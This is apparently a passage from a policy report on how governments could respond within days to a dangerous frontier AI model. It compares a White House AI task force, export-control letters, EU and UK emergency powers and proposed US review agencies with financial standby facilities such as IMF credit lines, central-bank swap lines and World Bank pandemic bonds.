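The risk study covers cybersecurity and infrastructure, biology and other research with military uses, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). These areas largely match the dangers a sudden release might bring.

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), so it has only the powers its members bring from their own jobs. Ferguson can take a company to court for deceiving consumers, and Michael can influence what the Pentagon buys, but the Force as a body can't order anyone to do anything. The companies' accord doesn't supply that authority, since Trump himself has called it "morally binding". The leaders' October instruction to report incidents is binding only in that sense.

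Its membership is also politically mixed, deliberately or not. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes a group that has to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Bessent and Wiles have quietly encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael are wary of slowing developers down. The group at least brings together two camps that spent April and May arguing through the press. Unlike the British committee of 2007, it has a chair and a president above it who can settle disputes. Kupor told Curi that rigid rules could quickly go out of date, and suggested that different federal agencies might end up regulating AI separately.

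That would bring back the original problem. None of the Force's four named leaders is from Commerce, which runs the existing reviews of new models. Kupor's department handles hiring and pensions for federal workers, and it's hard to see what it would contribute if a dangerous model suddenly appeared. Kupor himself, though, knows the industry from his career in Silicon Valley.

Less than two weeks after the Force was created, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, published *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* with the Council on Foreign Relations. He compares the self-regulatory body that the companies may set up with the one for American stockbrokers, which Clayton oversaw when he chaired the SEC. Nguyen wants the Force and the companies to agree in advance how they will notify each other of serious incidents. He also suggests that a national laboratory such as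 Sandia connect the security agencies with the companies' standard-setting, and that allies such as Britain's AI Security Institute have a seat. Such a seat would have been useful in June, when allied governments lost access to Mythos without warning.

### The Force in the December encryption scare

The cryptography warning of early December was the first big event of the Force's short existence, but the Force played little visible part in it. By then, most of the convening had happened elsewhere. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been talking to the administration since the summer, and that they told the NSA and CAISI their models were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. It also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause this work and that it is unclear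 whether all of them did. The NSA has since disputed reports that it asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

If VandeHei's account is right, the people in a small, private, standing channel kept a very sensitive secret for months and gave the NSA time to draft guidance. VandeHei's claim that the NSA is the only federal agency with the technical staff to test the best models is overstated, since CAISI tested GPT-5.6 in the summer. But the NSA's technical staff would explain why the president picked the official who oversees the intelligence agencies to chair the Force.

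The public part went less smoothly. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, set out the order of events:

- On Monday 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers said it was not practical.
- On Wednesday the NSA issued its call to adopt those same standards immediately.
- Also on Wednesday, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said in a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

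Each message was defensible on its own, but together they conflicted: the new locks had a theoretical weakness, everyone should install them at once, and there was no hurry. Bitcoin fell sharply, and even security experts struggled to judge how serious the danger was.

On Saturday 5 December the companies and the administration issued statements together. Clayton's statement, in which he called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential", is the only part of the response that the public can connect with the Force. It came three days after the NSA's warning, on day 51 of 120. Clayton may have done a good deal in private, but he also oversees the NSA in his ordinary job, so he could have done all of it without the Force.

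It was a missed chance to do what a convened group does best, which is to get the parties to agree on one message. A call between the four of them on Tuesday night would have required no new legal powers. The people who could have arranged it were all in government or already talking to officials, and the National Cyber Director co-led one of the Force's working groups.

### The case for ad hoc groups

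None of this shows that a permanent committee would have done better. The case for improvised groups is stronger than the Lehman weekend suggests, because their members can be chosen to suit the event. LTCM's rescuers were chosen because they had money at stake, whereas a standing committee consists of whoever holds certain offices. Responding to an AI model with dangerous biological capabilities would call for virologists and vaccine makers, who have no reason to attend quarterly meetings about software flaws.

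A temporary group also has no permanent powers to protect. The 14 banks wanted to recover their money and then disband. The British authorities in 2007, by contrast, each had a reputation and powers to protect, and in Washington a dispute over whether Commerce or the security agencies should test models delayed a policy for weeks.

Improvised groups can also make use of people nobody would have thought to appoint. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day. An independent researcher with no assigned role in the response stopped the spread that evening by registering a web address that the software checked. Chatham House found that informal information sharing between companies and officials during the attack was quick and effective.

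But the improvised response to WannaCry also relied on an existing institution. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, then barely seven months old, could coordinate it because people already trusted the centre's technical judgement. Hospitals that lacked good communication with the centre fared worse. Some shut down their systems as a precaution because central advice came too late, and the attack cost the health service £92 million.

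Chatham House concludes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. It relies on three case studies and mainly asks which crises lead to lasting reform, not which emergencies officials handled quickly. It also treats the 2008 response as a success, while acknowledging that this is disputed. Even so, the financial cases support its conclusion. Fisher could convene the firms in a day because the New York Fed dealt with them constantly, and his visit to Greenwich was possible because LTCM's partners took the Fed seriously. The G20's leaders could build on nine years of ministers' meetings.

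COVID-19 is the strongest counterexample to the idea that a big enough shock will produce cooperation by itself. The pandemic was large and urgent, but the World Health Organization could not compel anyone to act, governments argued over blame, and each country largely went its own way.

The sensible arrangement is to keep the same convener and choose the members for each event. A permanent office of a few people could hold the contact list, the security clearances and a draft agenda. A named official could chair whatever group it called together, with authority to decide if the members could not. The office's most useful routine work would be to identify whose consent each likely response needs. For Mythos, that would have included the water utilities and gas networks, which had to do the patching, and the allied governments that relied on the model. With time to prepare, a small staff might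 also notice a requirement like the Barclays shareholders' consent in 2008, which chief executives in an emergency weekend meeting might miss.

The Force could leave such an office behind. Otherwise its leaders will return to their main jobs on 12 February, and if a dangerous model appears the following week, the staff who know whom to call will be at the NSA and CAISI, as they were before October.

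## Legal powers to act within days

The people at a crisis meeting can use only the powers they already have. The Super Intelligence Force has no powers of its own. The US government relied on an export law when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

### What a government might need to order

A government that learns of a dangerous model might want to delay its release, limit who may use it, get it to defenders first, make the developer fix it, or have it withdrawn. Each order would have different effects on hosted and open-weight models.

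| Order | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | Works, as with GPT-5.6 | Works, but only until publication |
| Restrict who may use it | Works if the developer can tell its users apart | Fails once copies circulate, though cloud companies could screen customers who run them |
| Give defenders access first | Works, if there is enough computing power | Works only before publication, since attackers then have the model too |
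| Require fixes | Works within days or weeks | Improves new versions, but anyone can keep the old one |
| Withdraw the model | Works within hours | Removes the official download but not the copies |

The legal basis for acting before an open-weight release is weak. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate such models. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, advises building free-speech protections into any licensing of weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Export controls work only at certain chokepoints after publication, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Cloud companies are a plausible chokepoint, because few attackers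 own enough chips to run a very large model.

An order to withdraw a hosted model also works only if the developer can switch off every copy it is running. The AI Kill Switch Act, co-introduced by Representative Ted Lieu, would require companies to build in that ability, according to *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece against the bill. Unless the government also has the legal power to order a shutdown, the company decides whether to use the switch.

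### A dormant power: section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which Congress added in 1932, is one of the best examples of a dormant power. It lets the Fed, which normally lends only to banks, lend to almost anyone in an emergency. Before 2010, the main conditions were that circumstances were "unusual and exigent", at least five members of the Fed's board voted in favour, the borrower could not get adequate credit elsewhere, and the loan was secured to the satisfaction of the regional Reserve Bank that made it. The Reserve Banks lent about $1.5 million under section 13(3) in the 1930s and then nothing until 2008.

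On Friday 14 March 2008 the Fed used its emergency power to lend to Bear Stearns through J.P. Morgan. The board had only five members and one was travelling, so four governors approved the loan under an exception that Congress had added in 2002 for members who could not be reached. By Sunday the Fed had opened a lending programme for other securities dealers. In September it lent AIG $85 billion but did not lend to save Lehman Brothers, whose collateral officials considered inadequate. Some economists have since argued that Lehman had enough, so even a technical-sounding condition left a lot to officials' judgement.

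Many in Congress thought the Fed had gone too far in rescuing individual firms. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept the phrase "unusual and exigent" and restricted what the Fed could do once it had invoked it:

- It may lend only through a programme with broad eligibility, which the Fed's own 2015 rule defines as open to at least five borrowers.
- It may not lend to insolvent firms or set up a programme to save a particular company.
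- The collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses.
- The Treasury Secretary must approve the programme first.
- The Fed must end the programme in a timely and orderly way, and report to Congress while it runs.

The Fed could still act quickly under the new limits. In March 2023, it announced the Bank Term Funding Program during the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed. Banks could borrow for up to a year against government bonds, which the Fed counted at face value even though higher interest rates had lowered their market price. Banks had borrowed $11.9 billion by Wednesday. Critics reasonably asked whether a loan of $100 against a bond worth $85 met the rule on collateral. The Treasury had put up $25 billion to cover losses, and borrowers owed the full amount of their loans whatever happened to the bonds.

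Congress left the trigger for the Fed's lending power vague and narrowed what the Fed could do with it, and the Fed still responded within a weekend. The Fed's task was somewhat easier than an AI regulator's would be, because banks wanted the money. A developer ordered to withdraw its main product will hire lawyers, so a power over models needs to come with a quick hearing and a route to court, which a loan offer doesn't require.

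### Export controls as an emergency power

The Commerce Department's directive of 12 June was an "is informed" letter, which officials can use to tell one company, privately, that it now needs a licence to export something. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that a new rule needs, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Commerce had used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the letters usually concern particular buyers and often come before a public rule, and calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

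The regulations cited in the letter are a poor match for its restrictions. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia and China, but barred every foreign national. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology.

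The bigger problem is working out what Anthropic was exporting. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights, the dangerous content it produces, and access to the running model.

The weights are the easiest to control, because they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem.

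Some answers from a model might qualify too, because the rules cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks. But Commerce applied its licence requirement to the two models as a whole and did not single out any category of answer.

Access to a model is the hardest to bring under export controls. Under US law, releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not in itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A customer who queries Fable 5 sees an answer, not the weights or source code. In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend controls to foreign remote access, which suggests that existing law does not cover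 it.

Commerce's best reply is that access could amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on a large number of another model's answers. But Harvard Law Review notes that engineers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the rules still do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as an export.

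Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain. The Harvard view seems stronger for a ban this broad. The president's economic emergency powers would not have helped much, because the law granting them exempts "informational materials" and the Supreme Court struck down the administration's emergency tariffs under it in February. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the last controls a week later.

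Even if the directive was lawful, export control is an awkward tool here. It does not restrict Americans. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving every American customer, including any criminals. Export control also does not let officials order a repair or send the model to a water utility, though Commerce could bargain for concessions in return for a licence. It is weakest on open weights, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available.

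### A licensing system without a licensing law

An essay in Just Security on the 2 June executive order had argued that courts would quickly block any compulsory permit scheme without a statute behind it. The title of Conner's October article in Lawfare nevertheless describes a "de facto" licensing system, a case Conner had made earlier for the Center for American Progress. Conner argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but that the government now sets the standards, influences who gets a model early, and decides when the public gets it. The main evidence is the staged launch of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI opened to the public only after officials approved.

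Developers now seem to act as though they need permission, though a few weeks in one summer is thin evidence for a permanent system. Informal permission is in some ways worse than a licensing law, which would have criteria, a deadline and an appeal. OpenAI received only a request, so it had no order to challenge in court. The government's position is also weak, because if a developer refuses, officials have to rely on the same doubtful export rules.

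The secrecy also makes favouritism easier. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of an administration naming the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" with early access before an election, but not its Democratic counterpart. Nothing public suggests this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out because the framework is unpublished.

### Powers in Europe and Britain

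Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a large general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it. Before it can demand risk reduction, the Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, meaning one that could do large-scale harm across the EU. It can demand access to the model for that evaluation, which an independent scientific panel can prompt by issuing an alert. The Commission can fine a company that disobeys up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

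The procedure suits disputes better than emergencies. The Commission must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it makes a decision. In urgent cases it can decide first, provided that it hears the company as soon as possible afterwards, so it can legally act within days. It would still need evidence, and an evaluation from scratch could take weeks. The Act also does not require approval before launch, which makes it a poor defence against open-weight releases.

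Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 doesn't mention AI, but Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. The government can use this power only if an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Human welfare includes supplies of energy, water and money as well as life and health. The need must also be urgent, and existing law must be inadequate or too slow. The monarch normally makes the regulations by order on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging this would cause serious delay.

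That could be done within a day, before Parliament votes. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. The regulations must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act.

A model that was helping attackers shut down power stations would probably meet the test. A model that might do so next month is a harder case, because the emergency must have begun or be about to begin. Governments have also been reluctant to use the power. During COVID-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. Ministers who were reluctant to use it in a pandemic are unlikely to use it in response to a benchmark score. Britain may therefore have little power to act in the week before a disaster, despite having a very strong power to act afterward.

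### Proposals for an American power

In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would make developers submit their strongest models to the government's testing centre before release. Khan (2026) reviews it line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if testing overran a deadline. The requirement's force would therefore depend on the centre, which has about 30 staff, finishing its tests on time. Of the five delays, the plan would shorten recognition but not authorisation. Its backstop is legal liability for severe harm, which the blueprint covers in a single principle.

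OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan also worries that Congress could cancel those state laws long before the federal testing methods exist, which would end California's reporting duties with nothing working in their place.

Anthropic's rival plan goes further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in June that frontier models go through compulsory testing modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", two days before the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

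In November, Amodei (2026) gave a fuller outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which asks for laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* that Anthropic already follows a 14-day version of this wait.

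This proposal best covers models that companies use only internally, which an order about releases would miss. The wait is also unusual in requiring no finding of danger. It would give testers time automatically, but it would delay every developer even when nothing was wrong.

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes the closest equivalent to section 13(3) for AI. Congress would create an independent review agency with the existing testing centre as its technical core. The agency would review every frontier model for 30 days before release. If a threat were credible and acute, it could run a 72-hour emergency review and then impose a temporary order, and it would have to give the company a written determination within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a patch and monitoring,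 and a moderate increase in the risk of misuse might lead to narrower access. Tighter restrictions might follow only when a model had a dangerous ability and weak safeguards.

Seventy-two hours would be too short for a full evaluation of a frontier model, but Rasser argues that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already held from the earlier review. This approach would have suited the June dispute, because the main question was whether weaker models could do the same thing. It would work less well for a model that had skipped the review, or for a biological ability that needed laboratory work to confirm.

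The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses in January, which may improve a bill's chances, but the president could still veto it.

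### The objections

Critics of these plans often start with who is proposing them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules that a market leader helps write may favor market leaders. Khan describes how this could happen without bad faith, since compulsory audits and evaluations would impose costs on start-ups just as they reached the frontier, and an agency that keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the most expert company.

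Rasser replies that June already looked like capture, because a private report from Amazon's chief executive to a cabinet secretary set off the ban, and no independent body checked the report. The point is fair, although Amazon's motives were mixed, since it was a large investor in Anthropic as well as a competitor. Capture can therefore happen without an agency, but whether an agency would resist it depends on details such as fixed terms for its leaders and funding from Congress instead of industry fees. Khan adds that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than the private auditors OpenAI has in mind.

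Good evidence supports the competitiveness objection. CEPA, a think tank, argues that the June shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. Legion told the court that losing access was eroding its viability. But these are complaints about a sudden ban without reasons, and a company can plan around a scheduled 30-day review, particularly if much of it overlaps with the company's own testing. The review would do more harm to a developer with close competitors, because a month's delay can lose it customers to a rival that the law doesn't cover.

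Vague standards may be the hardest problem to fix. OpenAI's blueprint ties evaluation, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents. Four years later, officials still had not settled on a definition of a reportable incident. Some of the vagueness is avoidable. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep their tests classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether a review applies to them.

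### A narrow power or a broad one

Lawmakers can limit what triggers an emergency power, what it lets officials do, or how long it lasts. Existing and proposed powers differ in these limits.

| Power | Trigger | Fastest action | What officials can do | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 13(3), after 2010 | "Unusual and exigent" circumstances | A weekend | Lend through a broad programme | When the emergency passes |
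| Export-control letter | Officials' judgement | Hours | Require licences for foreign users | When Commerce decides |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Judged necessary; some measures need an evaluation | Days if urgent, otherwise weeks | Require fixes, restrict or withdraw | No fixed date |
| Civil Contingencies Act | Serious threat, urgent need, gap in the law | A day | Almost anything | 7 days without Parliament's approval, 30 with it |
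| Rasser's proposal | Credible, acute threat | 72 hours | Impose a proportionate temporary order | 30 days without a written finding |

A precise trigger protects companies best, but lawmakers have to decide what it measures. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two options. The first lets officials act only when a model adds materially to what an adversary can already do with other tools, and the second lets them act whenever a model has a sensitive ability, even a common one. The June ban fails the first test if Anthropic was right that weaker models found the same flaws. It passes the second, but so would a ban on nearly every frontier model.

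The test of added risk is better for hosted models, because officials can still withdraw them later. It is also harder to apply, since testers need current knowledge of every comparable model, so Hoefer expects agencies to gradually shift to the easier test. The case for acting on the ability alone is stronger before an open-weight release, because a mistaken decision to allow the release can't be reversed.

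Section 13(3) suggests that the law should be most precise about the remedy. Congress could let a named official who judged a threat credible and acute impose a short hold or limit access, but nothing more at that stage. Keeping a model off the market for longer would require a written finding of added risk that a court could review. Officials might abuse a short hold by renewing it repeatedly, so the law would have to cap renewals.

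Limiting the remedy could also encourage developers to report what they find. In the earlier example, a developer faced a 30 percent chance of a $100 million ban if it reported and a 10 percent chance if it stayed silent. If an honest report could lead to at most a two-week hold costing $10 million, while a company caught hiding the ability still faced the full ban, reporting would cost $3 million on average (0.3 × 10) and silence $10 million (0.1 × 100). The developer would then do better to report, even with no extra penalty.

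Supporters of broad discretion can point to December's cryptography findings, which no list of dangerous releases would have covered. Withdrawing a model could not have removed a weakness in the mathematics. An order forbidding researchers to publish would have raised First Amendment problems, because American courts very rarely let the government stop publication in advance. The two companies withheld their methods voluntarily. A legal power broad enough to compel that would be hard to write and harder to defend in court, so officials facing a similar discovery at a less cooperative company may have little besides persuasion.

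## Arranging resources in advance: lessons from standby facilities

Withdrawing a model does not help the people who have to repair software or protect patients. They need access to the model, computing power, skilled help and money. If a government starts negotiating for these after the news breaks, it adds weeks to the delay in delivering them.

Financial authorities face the same problem with emergency money, and they address it with standby facilities, which work much like overdrafts. The lender assesses the borrower before a crisis, a step known as prequalification, and the two sides agree on the limit, price and repayment terms. The borrower often pays a small annual fee for this arrangement. In a crisis, the borrower sends a short notice and receives the money.

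The table compares four such facilities.

| Facility | What releases the money | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMF Contingent Credit Lines, 1999–2003 | The country's request and a further IMF review | Usually three to five times a country's quota | Never |
| IMF Flexible Credit Line, since 2009 | The country's request | No fixed limit; Mexico's peaked at about $88 billion | One drawing in its first 15 years |
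| Central bank swap lines, standing since 2013 | The other central bank's request | No fixed limit | About $450 billion outstanding in May 2020 |
| World Bank pandemic bonds and swaps, 2017–2020 | A formula | $425 million, of which $196 million for a coronavirus | Once, in April 2020 |

### A credit line that nobody wanted

In the Asian crisis of 1997–98, investors also pulled money out of countries with sound policies. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) created the Contingent Credit Lines in 1999 to protect such countries. A government could qualify in calm times for a credit line worth several times its quota, the share it pays into the IMF. If a crisis elsewhere spread to its country, the government could ask for the money, but the IMF's board would first review whether the country still deserved it.

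No country applied for the IMF's Contingent Credit Lines, even after the IMF made access to the first portion of the loan more automatic and cut the interest rate and the fee in 2000. IMF staff concluded in February 2003 that the facility was unlikely to meet its aims as designed. Extending it required 85 percent of the votes on the board, which its supporters did not have, and it expired that November (IMF 2003).

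Stigma was one reason countries did not apply. A healthy government that asked for a crisis line might have made investors suspect that it expected trouble, and leaving could have looked worse than never joining. A report that the IMF summarised in 2000 raised the question of how a country could give up its line without setting off a crisis. The second review also deterred countries, because it left the money uncertain when they would most need to count on it.

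A rough calculation shows how these reasons combine. Let *p* be the yearly chance that a country needs the money, *a* the chance that the money arrives when the country asks, and *B* the loss it would avoid. Let *f* be the annual fee and *s* the yearly cost of stigma. Joining makes sense when

p × a × B > f + s

Suppose a country has a 4 percent chance of a crisis in which the line would save it $10 billion. If it thinks it has a 50 percent chance of passing the second review, the line is worth $200 million a year (0.04 × 0.5 × 10 billion). With a fee of $25 million and a stigma cost of $250 million, it would not sign up. Abolishing the fee would not change that decision, but abolishing the second review would, because the line would then be worth $400 million. These figures are invented, but the example may help explain why cheaper terms did so little in 2000.

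Prequalification itself also drew objections. In 2000 the Meltzer Commission, which Congress had set up to study the IMF and similar bodies, recommended that the IMF lend mostly to countries that had qualified beforehand. Four members dissented, arguing that such a rule "would almost certainly preclude its supporting countries of great systemic importance", since a country whose collapse would hurt many others might not qualify. Other economists doubted that the IMF would keep its promise to turn away unqualified countries if a large one was in trouble.

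### The credit line that replaced it

The IMF tried again in March 2009 with the Flexible Credit Line. A country still has to qualify on its record, but it can then draw the full amount at any time with no later conditions, as the IMF (2024) explained when it renewed Colombia's line. A two-year line has one review at the halfway point, whether or not there is a crisis.

Mexico signed up for a credit line of about $47 billion in April 2009, and Poland and Colombia followed within weeks. Because the whole world was in recession, any one application was hard to read as a sign of hidden weakness. By the end of 2025, seven countries had held a credit line. Mexico has had one continuously since 2009, although it is now in its eleventh version and has shrunk (Reuters, *IMF approves fresh, smaller $24 billion credit line for Mexico*, 2025).

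Colombia was the first country to draw on the IMF's Flexible Credit Line (FCL), taking $5.4 billion in December 2020 from a line that had reached $17.2 billion that September. GlobalCapital's *Colombia becomes first to draw IMF FCL, could shun bonds* suggested that the government would use the loan instead of bonds to complete its foreign borrowing. So even the one drawing served more as convenient budget finance than as a rescue.

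Supporters can fairly say that a credit line meant to reassure investors has succeeded if nobody draws on it, but the countries that qualify are those least likely to have a crisis anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the line adds. Its small membership also supports the dissenters' point, since most of the countries that needed IMF money during the pandemic could not have qualified.

The fear that leaving a standby facility will trigger a run on the country seems exaggerated. The IMF suspended Colombia's access to its credit line in 2025, pending a review, as the government's deficit widened. Colombia then cancelled the line from 1 October (IMF, 2025), and no run followed. Morocco is leaving gradually, by requesting a smaller line each time it renews (IMF, 2025).

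### Dollars between central banks

Many banks outside the United States lend dollars that they have borrowed for short periods. When they can no longer borrow dollars, their own central banks cannot print them. Through a swap line, the Federal Reserve gives another central bank dollars in exchange for its currency. Both agree to reverse the trade at the same exchange rate on a fixed date, at most about three months later. The other central bank pays interest, lends the dollars to banks it supervises, and takes the loss if one of them fails to repay.

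The Fed opened temporary dollar swap lines with the European Central Bank and the Swiss National Bank in December 2007, and had lines with 14 central banks by the end of October 2008. About $580 billion was outstanding in December 2008. The Fed closed the lines in February 2010, then had to reopen some in May when Greece's debts frightened investors. In October 2013 the Fed and the central banks of the euro area, Britain, Japan, Switzerland and Canada made their lines with one another permanent.

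Permanent swap lines saved time in March 2020. On Sunday 15 March, the six central banks that already had them announced cheaper terms and longer loans, and the new operations began that week. Nine other central banks, including those of South Korea and Brazil, had no lines in place, so the Fed announced temporary ones for them on 19 March. Four days is very quick for a new agreement, and was probably possible because most of the paperwork survived from 2008.

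Critics worry about moral hazard, the tendency of protection to encourage the risk it covers. A foreign bank that can count on emergency dollars has less reason to avoid borrowing them short-term. The economists Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis found that swap lines cap the extra cost of borrowing dollars abroad and increase foreign banks' investment in dollar assets. That increase could be a benefit or the hazard critics describe, depending on whether the investment is sensible. The Fed responds that it charges more than the normal market rate, and that the foreign central bank, which knows the borrowers, chooses among them and bears any losses.

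Letting other central banks decide who receives the Fed's money weakens accountability. At a hearing in July 2009, Representative Alan Grayson asked the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, which foreign institutions had received the money. Bernanke said he didn't know, because the other central banks had lent it out.

### Bonds that paid out late

The World Bank created its pandemic bonds after the Ebola epidemic of 2014, when money reached West Africa months after doctors needed it. In June 2017 the Bank sold $320 million of bonds and arranged $105 million of similar contracts. If an outbreak met preset conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go to the world's poorest countries. In return, investors earned 6.5 percentage points above the market rate on the safer bonds and 11.1 on the riskier ones, with Japan and Germany helping to pay.

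For a coronavirus, the main conditions were:

- Twelve weeks had passed since the outbreak began.
- At least 250 people had died in the developing countries that the bonds covered.
- At least 20 of the deaths were in a second country.
- Cases were still growing.

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | 0 | WHO learns of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan, and the 12 weeks begin |
| 1 February 2020 | 32 | WHO's count of deaths in China passes 250 |
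| 28 February | 59 | Iran has passed 20 deaths |
| 11 March | 71 | WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic |
| 24 March | 84 | The 12 weeks end |
| 17 April | 108 | The firm doing the calculations confirms that every condition has been met |
| 27 April | 118 | The World Bank announces how it will divide $196 million among more than 60 countries |

The growth test delayed the payout until April. By the time the firm confirmed that the test had been met, WHO had counted more than two million cases and almost 140,000 deaths. Without the 12-week wait, the payout could have come about seven weeks earlier, at the end of February, and without the second-country rule as well, it could have come at the start of February. Even then, the growth test might have delayed it, because new cases in China began to fall during that month while the virus spread elsewhere.

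The World Bank's ordinary lending, which needed a decision for each project, was faster than the bonds. On 2 April the Bank approved a first group of projects worth $1.9 billion in 25 countries, almost ten times the amount the bonds paid out two weeks later.

The bonds had already disappointed people by not paying out for the Ebola outbreak that began in the DRC in 2018. More than 2,000 people died, but too few of the deaths were in a second country to trigger a payment. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that the scheme waited for people to die. The same facility's more flexible cash fund, financed separately by donors, did pay about $60 million for that outbreak.

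The Bank could reply that the cash fund was meant for early action and the bonds for disasters too large for the fund. The bonds also weren't a bad deal as insurance, since their extra interest cost about $25 million a year, or $75 million over three years, and investors lost about $132 million. But a government fighting an epidemic cares more about when the money arrives than about the return on the premium. The payout conditions made sense for investors, who wanted a risk that a computer model could price and that no official could trigger out of sympathy. The Bank dropped its plans for a second bond issue.

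### What a designer can do about stigma and moral hazard

One way to reduce stigma is to enrol many institutions at once. In October 2008 the US Treasury persuaded nine of the largest banks to accept $125 billion of public capital on the same day, partly so that nobody could pick out the weak ones. Another way is to change how institutions apply for help. Banks had been reluctant to borrow from the Fed's regular lending window because doing so made them look desperate. In December 2007 the Fed began auctioning loans, and many more banks took part.

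Moral hazard is harder to remove, because the usual remedy is to make the facility less generous. A high price or a strict entry test discourages reckless users, but may also keep out those who need help most. The IMF chose strict entry tests, and the few countries that have joined its facility seldom need the money.

The clearest advantage of the swap lines and the Flexible Credit Line is that nobody has to approve the money again during the emergency. The older credit lines required a second decision by the lender, and the bonds paid out according to a formula that had to be acceptable to investors. In both cases, those who needed the money could not release it themselves.

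### Access to the model for defenders

The closest AI equivalent of a standby facility would be a list of organisations that may use a powerful new model before the public. A government could check each organisation's staff and security in advance, and agree terms with developers that open access automatically when a model exceeds a set test score. Project Glasswing did part of this for Mythos, but Anthropic wrote the list, and the Federal Reserve was still asking for access three months later.

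The executive order of June 2026 has the beginnings of a public version in its "trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. It also directs CISA to help smaller operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". Neither provision guarantees anyone access on a fixed date or at a fixed signal, so each new model could require a new round of selection. The same flaw contributed to the failure of the IMF's first credit lines.

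The Meltzer dissenters' objection applies here too. A strict security test would admit JPMorgan Chase and exclude a water company with one part-time technician, although attackers may well prefer the water company. The swap lines suggest a way around this, since the Fed leaves the vetting of individual Japanese and German banks to other central banks. A developer could likewise give the model to a few strong intermediaries, such as CISA or the security firms that already serve small utilities, and they could scan everyone else's systems. CISA would be a natural choice, but it lost about a third of its staff in the year to June 2026, according to Horizon.

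As with Bernanke's dollars, the developer would then know less about who ends up using the model, which matters more with a hacking tool than with money. Letting intermediaries run the scans and pass on only the results would limit this problem.

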